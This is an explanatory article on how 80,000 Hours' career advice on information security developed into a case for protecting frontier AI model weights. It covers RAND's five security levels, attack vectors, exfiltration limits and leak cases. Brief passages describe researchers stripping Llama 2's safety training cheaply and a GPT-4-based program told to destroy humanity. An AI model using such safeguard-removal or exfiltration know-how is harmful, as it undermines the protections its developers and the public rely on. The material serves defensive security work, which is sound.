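# 80,000 Hours' career review on information security and AI security

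## The first case for security careers, 2018 to 2022

80,000 Hours, named after the rough number of hours in a working life, is a nonprofit that gives free career advice to people who want their work to do good. Since the winter of 2022–23, its website has had a long guide to careers in information security, the work of protecting computer systems and information from unauthorised access, theft, leaks and tampering. The guide first gave general advice on defending many kinds of important organisations. 80,000 Hours moved the career onto its list of top recommendations in April 2023. In 2026 it rewrote the guide as *AI security*, mainly for people who already have security experience and might use it to reduce the dangers of advanced AI.

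The argument for security careers predates 80,000 Hours' review. It started at a foundation that began looking for a security expert in February 2018 and still had not found one more than a year later.

### How 80,000 Hours judges a career

80,000 Hours is part of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where their time or money would do the most good. It publishes problem profiles, which explain why a danger deserves more attention, and career reviews, which explain how a line of work might help, what the job is like, whom it suits and how to get in. *2022 in review* (2023), the organisation's selection from that year, ranges from software engineering and journalism to AI catastrophe and the governance of space.

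80,000 Hours rates a problem highly if a great deal is at stake (importance, or scale), few people and little money go into it already (neglectedness), and extra effort would make headway (tractability). The case for security depends heavily on neglectedness. One more person may be less useful on a vast problem that already has thousands of capable people than on a smaller problem that has twenty.

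80,000 Hours also tells readers in *Top career paths* that their impact depends on both the potential of a path and their ability to excel in it, so it can rank a career very highly and still steer many people away. It did both when it announced the promotion of information security in *Why we're adding information security to our list of priority career paths* (2023). It wrote that security skills are relevant to problems that score well on all three criteria, but that nobody should enter the field without some technical aptitude, or if the work would make them unhappy.

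80,000 Hours also publishes how thoroughly it has researched a career. Its page *Formal verification expert*, about people who prove mathematically that a program does what it should, is labelled "Sometimes recommended" and is based on a "shallow investigation", which means several interviews and at least half a day of reading. The 2026 security review is based on an "in-depth" investigation, but the organisation's early research on security careers was closer to shallow.

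### What there is to steal, and who might steal it

An AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, a company's computers adjust these numbers repeatedly until the model performs well, which costs a huge sum for the most capable models. Anyone who copies the weights and knows the model's structure can run the model without paying for the training. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the foundation Open Philanthropy, said in an interview that 80,000 Hours reused in *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025) that a thief can also train the model further and so undo whatever its makers did to keep it safe.

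Writers on this subject worry most about theft by governments and groups that work for them. These state-level attackers have money, staff and patience that ordinary criminals lack. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and widely read security commentator, explained the difference in an 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin and Harris's *Bruce Schneier on how insecure electronic voting could break the United States* (2019). Most criminals will take anyone's account, so it is enough to be harder to rob than the average person, but a state may want one particular target. Schneier said that if the US National Security Agency wanted to be in your computer, it would be there already, and that only the law or the agency's other priorities might keep it out. Defending against a state means making an attack difficult enough that the attacker goes elsewhere.

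Even cutting a network off from the internet, an "air gap", only slows such an attacker down. Schneier's example was Stuxnet, malware designed to cross an air gap into an Iranian nuclear site. Still, he thought Google had probably made itself secure against most governments after break-ins by Chinese and American agencies. Few companies have Google's resources. A commenter on Ladish and Heim's *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* (2022) doubted that an ordinary small or medium technology company could hold off a determined state, and thought it was untested whether even extraordinary effort would succeed.

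### Zabel and Muehlhauser's post

Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser worked at Open Philanthropy on global catastrophic risks (GCRs), which are risks of worldwide harm, such as from an engineered pandemic. In June 2019 they published *Information security careers for GCR reduction* on the Effective Altruism Forum, speaking for themselves and not for the foundation.

They argued that as AI improved, states and others would mount more skilful and better-funded attacks on the leading AI projects to steal what they called "AI-related intellectual property" (they did not yet mention weights). Unless strong security teams stopped these attacks, the first people to deploy a world-changing AI might be malicious or careless ones who never had to build it. Theft might also worsen the race between AI projects and push them to deploy systems before researchers had time to check that the systems were robust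 and did what their makers intended.

Zabel and Muehlhauser gave the clearest version of the race argument in a footnote. They argued that even if a project is far enough ahead not to fear being overtaken by a rival, its leaders will be more willing to run long safety checks when they are confident that nobody will steal the technology in the meantime. The argument does not depend on anyone having malicious intentions.

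In 2019 the case was a forecast, and they cited no actual theft of an AI system to support any of it. They appealed to what they took to be a common view among people who had studied the question for several years, and added that these people still disagreed about the details and about which risks were larger.

An AI company will try to fill its security jobs anyway, so one more worker may make no difference even if the danger is real. A newcomer's impact depends on how they compare with whoever would otherwise get the job. Zabel and Muehlhauser thought that someone who had spent years thinking about catastrophic AI risk might be more useful than an equally skilled ordinary hire. Such a person might focus more on defending against states, and might also argue inside the company for work on accidents as well as misuse.

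They saw uses for security people in research too. Some researchers thought the security mindset, the habit of looking for ways a system could fail or be attacked, would help make AI systems safe. (Schneier's example of this habit is a toy ant farm that came with a card to post to the manufacturer, who would mail back a tube of live ants. A hacker notices that the card could be used to send ants to anybody.) Others expected AI to automate both hacking and defence against it, or hoped that new cryptography would let rival AI projects prove to each other how they were using their computers. That last idea became a main part of the 2026 review.

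The case also applied to biosecurity, because people who study how to stop a pandemic or a bioweapon end up with lists of weak points, such as gaps in countermeasures, that an attacker could use. Zabel and Muehlhauser reported that many people in national security believed some states were running bioweapons programmes at the time, and states are also the most likely to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks. Fear of leaks was already hampering research that Open Philanthropy and its grantees wanted to do.

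### A job that nobody filled

Some of this came from experience. In February 2018 Open Philanthropy began a preliminary search for a full-time security expert to serve the organisations it funded. The expert would judge which protective measures were feasible and how much they would deter attackers, help grantees implement them, and build a field of security professionals concerned with catastrophic risk. The search had failed by the time Zabel and Muehlhauser wrote their post.

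Senior security professionals kept telling Open Philanthropy's staff that it was a seller's market. A talented expert could choose among jobs that paid six or seven figures a year, often with a large team to manage and more prestige than a foundation could offer. The work was also unusual. It covered several organisations with different needs and matched no standard job title, which would put off a cautious candidate. Open Philanthropy made hiring harder for itself, for understandable reasons. Its staff knew too little about security to judge applicants well, were wary of giving a stranger access to sensitive information, and feared that grantees would feel obliged to work with anyone their funder had hired.

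In the discussion under Zabel and Muehlhauser's post, a reader who had hired security consultants was surprised by this, having found it hard but no harder than hiring usually is. The reply was that Open Philanthropy had tried a few consultants and they had not met its needs. It wanted someone who could think through unfamiliar threats, including targeted attacks by states, then devise partly custom defences and train people to use them. The failed search is therefore weak evidence of a general shortage of security staff, and better evidence that few people could do this particular job and would take it.

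In 2019, Zabel and Muehlhauser estimated demand for security experts who focus on catastrophe at roughly 3 to 15 people, mostly for work on AI. They thought demand would more likely than not exceed 25 within ten years, and that it was at least plausible it would exceed 75 if AI projects grew and attacks on them became much fiercer and more sophisticated. In March 2025, with more than four of the ten years left, 80,000 Hours had 91 security-related vacancies on its job board. That count covers every level of seniority and doesn't measure demand for experts who focus on catastrophe, but 75 no longer looks far too high.

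These numbers are small for a basis of public career advice, and the authors knew it. When a commenter asked why some people advised against the path, one author recalled that the main worry had been how many high-impact roles would exist in the next couple of decades. The author thought there would probably be fewer than in AI policy, but that so few people both cared about catastrophic risk and suited the work that there might still not be enough of them to fill the roles.

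They also had doubts about the route into the field. They expected the training to be very challenging, didn't know exactly what it would involve or how many who tried would succeed, and said they were especially wary of strong recommendations. Their best guess was to learn in a top industry team, such as Google's, or perhaps in an agency like the NSA or its British counterpart GCHQ, though the people they consulted disagreed. They suggested the switch only to those who could accept the risk of not finding a directly relevant job within a couple of years, though the profession was well paid. One reader had already applied for a six-month rotation as a security engineer at Google and was to start the following Tuesday.

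Another commenter thought it might be better to start with experienced security practitioners and persuade them to care about catastrophic risk, because people in security seemed to have a distinctive way of thinking that training alone might not produce. But many of the practitioners the commenter knew thought effective altruists were wrong about such risks.

### Schneier's objection

Bruce Schneier was one such practitioner. Robert Wiblin, then director of research at 80,000 Hours, invited him onto the podcast because of the post and put its argument to him. Schneier agreed that computer security was a great way to improve the world, because everything else depends on it, but he did not agree that AI and biology gave it special importance. He said he was "less worried" about those and read out a passage from his book in which he calls the fear of AI a mirror of our own society. He argued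 that most of the risks of driverless cars already exist in internet-connected cars with drivers, and that most of the risks of robot soldiers already exist in autonomous weapons. He said people should join the field because they are worried about the iPhone, not the Terminator, and that solutions to today's problems would carry forward.

Wiblin answered that the stakes would rise as the systems did more. Schneier partly agreed, saying that at some point a difference in degree becomes a difference in kind, though nobody knows where. This concession matters because if losing a much more capable model would be a different kind of loss, today's priorities are a poor guide to how well a company should guard it.

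Schneier also distrusted secrecy. He argued that ideas for doing harm are easy to come up with but hard to carry out, and that keeping a dangerous idea secret gains only two or three weeks before another laboratory has it too. This weakens the biological half of the case, which is largely about ideas, more than the AI half, because a rival can't reproduce a trained model just by having the idea for it. Schneier would probably have rejected that distinction. He said that companies do keep their trained models secret, but not for long, and that their security will come from moving fast, since today's best model will not be the best in six months. That may be enough for a company that only wants to stay ahead of its competitors, but it doesn't address the concern of Zabel and Muehlhauser, who worried about what a reckless owner might do with a stolen copy and considered haste one of the dangers.

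Schneier also disagreed with 80,000 Hours on method. The organisation ranks careers by expected impact, whereas he saw no need to optimise. When people ask him how they can help, he tells them to find an organisation they believe in and help it.

### The 2020 list

80,000 Hours took note of the doubt. In June 2020 it posted a list of promising careers on the Effective Altruism Forum, all outside its priority paths, which were the careers it then ranked highest. In August it published a version on its own site, *Ideas for high-impact careers beyond our priority paths* (2020). The staff had asked six advisers which paths people undervalued, and leaned towards including any idea mentioned twice. Information security was on the list, along with journalism, AI hardware, the history of large societal trends and formal verification.

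The entry relies mainly on the 2019 post's argument that powerful technologies will need protection from misuse, theft and tampering, that few security experts focus on catastrophic risks, and that demand for security experts will probably be high over the next ten years. It mentions Schneier's disagreement about AI and biorisk in half a sentence and does not respond to it. 80,000 Hours thought security might be as promising for many people as its priority paths, but did not make it one because it had not spent much time investigating how people in the field could best succeed and do good.

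80,000 Hours' early practical advice was brief. A reader could aim for a security job at a top AI company, or start in government or at a large technology firm and move later to a more important project. Private firms usually paid better, but public service might be better preparation for a high-level security clearance and classified work. Studying the systems one wanted to protect, or entering "capture the flag" contests, in which players break into or defend computers for practice, might be better than earning certificates.

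### The first full review

The research followed about two years later, in Jarrah Bloomfield's *Information security in high-impact areas* (2022). 80,000 Hours first published the review on 18 December 2022, according to the notes to its audio version. But *EA Organization Updates* (2023), a monthly round-up of news from effective altruist organisations, lists it as a January 2023 release, and a copy appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum on 16 January. A shorter page may have come before it, since 80,000 Hours called the review "recently updated" in April 2023 and an undated index on its site lists information security under "Sometimes-recommended careers".

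Bloomfield opened with the hacking of John Podesta, the chair of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. In March 2016 Podesta received a forged warning that someone had his Gmail password. The campaign's IT team wrongly told him that the message was legitimate, somebody clicked the link, and Russian intelligence hackers got the emails that they leaked in the last weeks of the race. Bloomfield concluded that security keeps an organisation able to do its work, so a security job does about as much good as the organisation it protects. AI companies were one example, alongside researchers with dangerous genetic sequences, grantmakers with confidential files, and governments. Bloomfield also warned that many firms practise security only to satisfy regulators, and that a specialist at such a firm may achieve very little.

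Bloomfield offered a new version of Zabel and Muehlhauser's comparison with the ordinary hire. Bloomfield argued that standard industry advice serves profit and compliance, so someone who understands a charity's or laboratory's purpose can protect it better. A reader of the January copy questioned why the organisation couldn't just tell its contractors what worried it. Someone replied that a company with altruistic aims had done that, but its contractors still produced a policy telling staff not to be the reason the company lost a sale. The respondent added that many security professionals do not try to defend against states. These are anecdotes, but they fit what Open Philanthropy had found with its own consultants.

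The January text has only a few sentences about AI itself, and none of them mention model weights. By June 2023, when 80,000 Hours released the audio version, the review had a separate section on the security of advanced AI systems.

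## The 2023 review and its advice to newcomers

Bloomfield uses the Podesta case to show how much can depend on an organisation's security staff. The aide who called the forged email legitimate later told *The New York Times* that he had recognised it as an attack, one of dozens the campaign was receiving, and had meant to type "illegitimate". The hackers got about 60,000 emails. Bloomfield thinks the leak may have contributed to Clinton's defeat, though a close election has many causes.

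The story is a weaker argument for choosing this career than it seems. The campaign already had IT staff, who recognised the attack and sent a safe link for changing the password, and one more competent person might have made the same typo. But Bloomfield argues that good security people build systems in which a single mistake is less likely to cause a serious breach, and that important organisations often neglect this.

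### Which organisations to protect

The January 2023 review covers far more than AI. State-sponsored hackers may target a group that monitors dangerous pathogens or works to reduce international tensions, to steal its information or to reach other valuable targets through it. Criminals may target a grantmaking foundation because it moves large sums, and they can divert a payment by forging a change of bank details. Bloomfield thinks it may be especially valuable to protect information that could make human extinction more likely if it leaked. Holders of such information include AI laboratories, biologists, and foundations that know the strategies of groups working on extinction risks.

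Governments hold weapons technology and diplomatic secrets, but Bloomfield is lukewarm about working for them. Established bureaucracies resist change, so a specialist may achieve little there, although any success could have far-reaching effects. Bloomfield advises people in government to keep checking whether their work makes a difference. A job at a national security agency can also prepare someone for work on cybersecurity policy.

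This text does not mention model weights, and the closest phrase is "powerful AI technology". Even in the June recording of Bloomfield's review, the new section on advanced AI takes up just over one of the twenty minutes.

Bloomfield also considers security a safer choice than other technology jobs for someone who worries about doing harm. When hackers break into a company, much of the damage may fall on other people, such as customers whose private information it holds. Preventing the attack therefore helps even if the company itself does no particular good. This argument works well for customer data but is less convincing for a company whose own product may be dangerous, because protecting that company also helps it keep operating.

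### The promotion of April 2023

When 80,000 Hours made information security a priority path, it focused on pandemics and AI catastrophe, which it ranked among the world's most pressing problems. It repeated Zabel and Muehlhauser's two main arguments, that theft could give reckless actors dangerous technology and that poor security could contribute to a race.

The newer evidence came from conversations with many people at key organisations, particularly AI companies, who often told 80,000 Hours that security roles were very important and hard to fill. Many of these organisations wanted staff who cared about preventing catastrophe. Employers know which jobs they can't fill, but they also benefit from a larger pool of applicants. 80,000 Hours gave no figure for how many such jobs there were.

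The review also described the career as a good fallback, because someone who never finds a job at an important organisation will still have skills that other employers want. This partly addresses the 2019 worry that there would be few high-impact roles. It reduces the risk to a newcomer's own career, but doesn't make them more likely to benefit the world.

To show that demand would last, 80,000 Hours cited a US government projection that employment of information security analysts would grow by 35% between 2021 and 2031. Bloomfield gave their median pay in 2021 as over $100,000 a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Information Security Analysts* (2026), which has the latest official figures, projects 21% growth between 2025 and 2035 and lists median pay of $129,180 in May 2025. That growth is still far above the 3% the bureau expects for all occupations. The bureau counted 192,900 of these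 jobs in 2025 and expects about 14,100 openings a year. Only about 4,000 of those would be additional jobs, and most of the rest would replace people who retire or change occupation.

The pay is high but not unusual for skilled technical work. Software developers earned slightly more, with a median of $134,040. The figures cover all kinds of employers, mainly computer services and finance firms, so they can't be used to estimate how many people get jobs defending a laboratory against a foreign government. Bloomfield suggests that a well-paid specialist can also do good by donating, but expects direct work for a particularly important organisation to do more.

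### Ways into the field

Bloomfield tells beginners to try the work first. They can follow a hacking tutorial, set up a web server and secure it, scan their home network for weaknesses, or recreate a famous software flaw in a test environment and exploit it. A knack for working out how computer systems behave and enjoyment of the security mindset are both good signs, but neither is required.

Nova DasSarma, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, gave similar advice in an interview that 80,000 Hours reused in its 2025 compilation. DasSarma recommended capture-the-flag sites and CVE, a public database of known software flaws whose entries often include a working example of the attack. DasSarma warned that breaking into a stranger's website for practice is "very illegal" and that few owners will give permission to someone with no security background. DasSarma also thought that a strong software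 engineer who wanted to work at an AI company could pick up the machine learning fairly easily.

The traditional route is a degree in computer science or a related subject, with courses on networks, operating systems and hardware. Bloomfield recommends adding at least one course in machine learning and a part-time IT job, because practice differs from what universities teach. People without a degree can start on an IT help desk or in a junior software role and move into security later, as many people in the field did.

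A commenter on the forum copy worried that the review might nudge readers towards university. Bloomfield, who posts there as Jarrah, answered that anyone with enough IT skill to get an entry-level job should take one, and that a degree would help others with motivation and give them a credential for getting hired. The Bureau of Labor Statistics describes a bachelor's degree and related work experience as typical, but notes that some people enter the field with a high school diploma and industry training.

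Certificates are optional. Bloomfield thinks a reputable one, such as CompTIA Security+ or the OSCP for penetration testers, may help someone get a first job, especially if they don't have a degree. Certificates in one vendor's products are rarely worth having unless a particular job calls for them. The bureau is more favourable to certificates in general and reports that many employers prefer candidates who have them.

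Schneier refused to name a best route. In another of the interviews that 80,000 Hours reused, he said that students always ask him for one and that he tells them to drop the word "best", because they will do better at something that excites them than at a supposedly better job that makes them miserable. Unlike medicine and law, security has no set path, and he recommended wandering through it and trying different things. He could be relaxed about this because he believed there were hundreds of thousands of unfilled security jobs in the United States alone. That is more than the bureau's count of all information security analysts, so he was presumably using a much broader definition of security jobs.

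### The first job

Bloomfield recommends starting in defence. A small nonprofit or start-up can often afford only one security specialist, who must look after laptops, cloud systems, applications and staff accounts, and persuade colleagues to accept extra steps in their work. A job as a security analyst or engineer teaches this range of skills. Penetration testers, whom clients pay to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, learn a lot about attacks but may see less of how hard it is to put defences in place. Most work for security firms and have little choice of clients. A commenter who had spent more than six years in the field, partly in the Israeli military, agreed that defenders were more useful and cautioned against practising attack for years as preparation for defence.

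Bloomfield advises newcomers to start at an organisation that is already good at security, such as a technology company, a financial firm, a security specialist or a government cyber agency. There they can see what good practice looks like and ask experienced colleagues what is feasible. A small organisation with an important mission may have nobody to teach them.

DasSarma said that newcomers get more mentoring at a large company like Google, but that other people there have already solved many of the hard problems and built tools that hide them. At the start-ups where DasSarma had worked, staff had to design everything from scratch. DasSarma suggested that people at large companies make up for this with their own projects, preferably ones with users who will ask for things.

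Bloomfield's list of good places to learn includes security consultancies. A junior consultant had argued against them on the Effective Altruism Forum in February 2022, after a year and five projects at a large firm. On a typical project, a consultant would ask whether the client had installed a certain product, and if the client said it was too expensive, would report that the system was highly insecure. On other projects, the team chose scores from one to five by feel and then used them in elaborate calculations. The junior consultant had mostly learned to produce slides with less effort, and thought newcomers would do better to study alone, set up a home network and enter capture-the-flag contests.

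Five projects are a tiny sample, and the author admitted that consulting elsewhere might be very different. But in the comments, people who had received consultants' advice told similar stories, which also fit Bloomfield's warning about compliance. A newcomer who still wants to join a consultancy should at least find out whether its clients end up more secure.

### Why not just hire contractors?

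The reader who asked why organisations couldn't simply tell contractors what worried them had found a weak point in the review, because organisations that can do this have little need for people who understand both security and the cause. Bloomfield replied with the story of the contractors and the lost sale, adding that the company had explained its motives clearly. Bloomfield could see why the contractors had trouble understanding those motives, since companies often pretend to care more about their mission than about money.

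Bloomfield's other example was a conversation with the head of security at a large technology company about the harm that a leak from an AI start-up could do to the world. The head of security suggested that AI companies buy cyber insurance. Bloomfield objected that insurance would not stop a foreign state from using a stolen language model to brainwash its citizens. The head of security agreed, but only after pointing out that nobody could sue the AI company for that. Bloomfield attributed this response to a habit of thinking only about risks to the company, not to callousness.

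Bloomfield still saw a use for contractors in well-defined technical jobs, such as installing a security product. The reader went further, arguing that if the trouble is that experts don't understand the mission, a consultancy could teach organisations how to brief and manage contractors, and relatively few people would need to learn security themselves. The reader compared security to psychiatry, which is very useful to people trying to do good, but which the reader would hardly recommend to anyone who didn't already have much of the expertise.

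The commenter who had served in the Israeli military liked the idea of a consultancy, but thought it should start with one or two organisations before trying to help ten. The commenter also thought somebody inside each organisation should be personally responsible for its security, with the power to make decisions and the knowledge to judge outside advice. Consultants often don't carry that responsibility, though they might help recruit the person who does. That person could tell the chief executive that someone could currently steal all the company's intellectual property for about $100,000, and then choose policies that didn't annoy the staff too much. The review's editor found this plausible in many cases, depending on an organisation's size and needs.

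This is a good answer on responsibility, but it doesn't answer the reader's point about numbers, because one head of security per organisation is not many people. Bloomfield also agreed that people who can do the job tend to be senior, that the industry has too few of them, and that effective altruists tend to be early or midway through their careers. That is awkward for a review with so much advice for beginners, who would need years to become the senior people these organisations lacked.

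Holden Karnofsky said the biggest objection he heard to promoting security work was a broader form of the contractor question, that AI companies could just hire the best people already in the profession. He answered from experience, including Open Philanthropy's failed search. When he asked one security professional to look out for candidates, the person laughed and said everyone asked that. In the interview that 80,000 Hours reused, Karnofsky also argued that a company can't add security at the last minute and needs the right people years ahead, while it is still forming its culture and practices. He allowed that AI might one day be so important that AI companies could hire all the best security people, but he thought they were nowhere near that point.

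By May 2024, Bloomfield was trying to temper some of the enthusiasm of people at conferences who kept asking how to retrain as security specialists. In *We need non-cybersecurity people too* (2024), Bloomfield wrote that having too many specialists would not be ideal, even for security. Skilled engineers and administrators who aren't security specialists make an enormous difference because they build reliable systems, which are easier to secure. Bloomfield thought an organisation with an IT team and one security specialist would probably be safer than one with a security team and no other technologists.

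## The argument about stolen model weights, 2022 to 2026

Bloomfield's review covered how to protect important organisations in general, while guests on 80,000 Hours' podcast were arguing more narrowly for protecting the weights of the most capable AI models.

### Costly to train, cheap to copy

Nova DasSarma, whose job at Anthropic included keeping hackers away from its models, discussed the problem on the podcast in 2022. In the notes to that episode, 80,000 Hours wrote that training a leading model could cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, but the finished model might take up only a few gigabytes and run on an ordinary laptop. Companies also had to store these models on servers connected to the internet.

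Sella Nevo, a researcher at the American nonprofit RAND, gave figures two years later in Rodriguez and Harris's *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024). Training had cost an estimated $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a large language model usually cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, which are words or pieces of words. By then the leading models took up terabytes and were too large for a laptop, so a thief would need proper servers and some expertise. Nevo thought this was a minor obstacle compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars the thief would save.

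A thief also escapes the company's monitoring, which works only when people use the model through the company's servers. The retraining that Karnofsky warned about can also be cheap. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish (2024) said that he and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, had removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. Llama 2 was not very capable, but Ladish thought the usual safety training would not stop someone who had the weights of a stronger model either.

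States have the means to steal well-guarded files. Nevo's main example was the SolarWinds hack, which began in 2019. Investigators attribute it to a group working for Russian foreign intelligence. The hackers broke into a company that makes network management software and hid a back door in its updates. About 18,000 organisations installed the updates, and the hackers chose more than 200 of them to spy on, including Microsoft and the Pentagon. Their access went undetected for about 14 months.

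In the interview that 80,000 Hours reused, Karnofsky said that in almost every good future with AI he could think of, it mattered whether someone evil stole the weights. Nevo worried most about people using a stolen model for something terrible, such as making a biological weapon. He mentioned that less than a month after GPT-4's launch, someone built a program on top of it and told it to destroy humanity, though the program made little progress.

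But states are better able to steal weights than terrorists or pranksters, and a state is more likely to want a stolen model for economic or military advantage. The argument about mass murder therefore needs an extra step, in which the state misuses the model itself, handles it carelessly or loses its copy to somebody worse. The argument about a race between AI projects, which Zabel and Muehlhauser made in 2019, doesn't need that step.

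### RAND's five security levels

Nevo's interview drew on *Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND (2024) had published shortly before. For the report, he and his co-authors interviewed 32 people. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, whose models are among the most capable of their time, and four were independent AI experts who had worked at such companies. The others were six security specialists from government, six from the security industry and two experts on insider threats.

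From these interviews and published sources, RAND listed 38 "attack vectors", or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. Attackers can run unauthorised code, steal login details, defeat the access control system or go around it. They can also exploit weaknesses particular to AI systems, eavesdrop on isolated networks, enter the building, tamper with a supplier's products or recruit an employee. The vectors range from password guessing to military takeover. RAND usually required evidence that someone had used a vector in a real attack. It also included some vectors that most of the experts who commented considered new but likely, and a few that several experts said had been used in secret.

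The experts judged how feasible each attack vector was for five classes of attacker, on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each score is for a single operation against an average technology company with only basic security, and an attack counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to obtaining the weights. Eight vectors scored 1 for the three weakest classes but higher for at least one of the two strongest, which consist mainly of states. A company that prepares only for criminals and disgruntled employees could overlook all eight.

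RAND then described five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each class of attacker. It generally put a defence at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the attack it was meant to stop. Each level also includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Approximate scale of one operation | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs |
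| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, external security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million, or an employee with access | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading states | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
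| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state resources | Weights in storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

RAND says that a system at SL4 "can likely thwart" most of the relevant attacks, but for SL5, the highest level, it says only that someone could plausibly claim this. It also thought that nobody could achieve SL5 in 2024, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

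SL3 is the first level that deals with insiders, and Nevo used arithmetic to show why they are so hard to guard against. If a company gives 50 employees full access to the weights and is 98% sure that each one won't steal them, the chance that none of them does is 0.98^50, or about 36%, assuming their decisions are independent. Real employees' decisions are not independent, and 98% is only an example, but the calculation shows why it helps to give fewer people access. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unrealistic.

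### How much the experts could know

The interviews are good evidence about common attacks. Security companies see tens of thousands of such attacks every year, and the experts mostly agreed about what amateurs and criminals can do and what SL1 and SL2 should contain.

The experts disagreed much more about state attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND's scores are rough averages of such opinions, and most experts commented on only a minority of the attack vectors. People with national security experience said that the public never learns of most of the strongest attacks, so RAND thought it might be underestimating the threat.

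RAND's scores can't give the probability that a particular company will lose its weights, and they aren't based on attacks against companies built to its specifications. They are more useful as a checklist. Even if the exact scores are wrong, a company that has spent heavily on software security but lets visitors walk up to its servers can use them to see what it has missed.

The experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was important to run basic infrastructure well and to use confidential computing, which protects data even while a chip is processing it. In mid-2024, RAND considered confidential computing promising but not yet ready for protecting model weights.

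### Slowing a thief down

The SL4 limit on how fast data can leave can help even after an attacker has got in. For example, a thief could send out a one-terabyte model (8 trillion bits) in about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second, but would need about 93 days at 1 megabit per second, which would give the company far longer to notice.

Customers might not notice such a limit, because text takes up far less data than weights. Nevo estimated that ChatGPT produced at least 100 billion bits a day in 2024, an average of only about 1.2 megabits per second, though he thought the true figure was probably much higher. RAND's experts argued heatedly about the idea. Some called it extremely useful and said it would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive.

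Slowing the transfer helps only if someone is monitoring it. The SolarWinds hackers' 14 months would have been enough to take more than four of these one-terabyte models at the slower speed. A thief might also compress the weights first. Nevo said that models can work reasonably well with only four of every 16 bits, which would cut the 93 days to about 23. The limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building, stealing a second copy from a less secure server, or training a rival model on the original model's answers.

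### Would a top state succeed anyway?

In the interview that 80,000 Hours reused, Wiblin raised the objection to Karnofsky that even the greatest computer security effort in history might only raise the cost of stealing a model to a billion dollars, which China could easily afford.

Karnofsky replied that people often fail at very hard things, whatever their budget. A state might bungle several attempts and lose months, and by the time it succeeded the company might have a better model. He also thought it mattered whether a state could steal a model without getting caught, because other countries could punish a theft they detected. He didn't see a good alternative either, because refusing to train dangerous models would work only if everyone in the world agreed to it forever.

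Nevo also rejected the fatalists' view, pointing out that states had sometimes wanted information badly and failed to get it. But Karnofsky's answer depends on what people do with the extra months. If a company only trains a more powerful model, it will soon have an even more dangerous model that could be stolen. The delay is worth more if the company does safety work or governments prepare.

### What the companies have done

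Ladish, who had worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022, gave an "informed guess" in a February 2024 talk that most leading AI companies were between SL2 and SL3. Security at that level would protect them fairly well against opportunists, but not against a state making a moderate effort. Ladish thought they needed SL5 because it was realistic to expect the most capable states to make AI companies a priority.

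In 2022, Anthropic's security team consisted of Ladish and one colleague, both part-time. By the time of the talk, it had a few dozen people and planned to double soon. Ladish thought the problem was easier to solve than making AI systems share human goals, because it required no new fundamental science.

Ladish thought that companies' commercial interest in protecting their most valuable property might take them to SL3 or even SL4, but expected them to stop short of SL5 without government involvement. SL5 might cost about a third of an AI company's budget, and a preliminary version of RAND's work had suggested that the research could take as long as five years. A company that paid for this would fall behind competitors that didn't, while the rest of the world would suffer much of the harm from a theft. Ladish admitted that the cost estimate was very rough, but the argument holds even if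 the true figure is much lower.

In 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework committed the companies to stricter safety requirements for more capable models. RAND found in 2024 that such policies did not yet include concrete plans for security, and offered its security levels as a rough blueprint.

In July 2026, RAND published *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a companion study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues about protecting companies' technical know-how. They thought most frontier companies might already be taking the lower-level measures, which resemble ordinary good practice, but expected the top two levels to require major sacrifices and possibly government help. They based this on their impression of the industry and didn't inspect the companies, so it can't confirm or replace Ladish's guess, which is now almost three years old.

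### Leaked weights and stolen secrets

The two leaks of capable models' weights that Nevo discussed in 2024 involved little security. Meta was giving its first Llama model to almost anyone who asked when somebody put it online in 2023. In 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's customers uploaded Miqu, a model that the French company had shared fairly freely with clients. Mistral's chief executive jokingly suggested that the uploader credit the company. Neither case shows that an attacker can take weights from a company that is trying hard to keep them. Ladish suspected that states had already done so, but named no case.

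The best-documented theft from a leading AI company was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. He copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information about Google's AI technology to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to trial evidence summarised in China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). At the time, Ding was secretly dealing with two Chinese technology companies, one of which he founded. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

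A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. On 20 August a federal judge threw out part of the verdict (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026), acquitting Ding of espionage but upholding the conviction for stealing trade secrets (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and found too little evidence that Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government. The United States sanctioned Ding's company and four related investment entities in October. Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

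This case is therefore good evidence of the danger from insiders, but not from states. If anything, the judge's description makes the case more worrying for Google, because a disorganised thief copied its secrets for almost a year.

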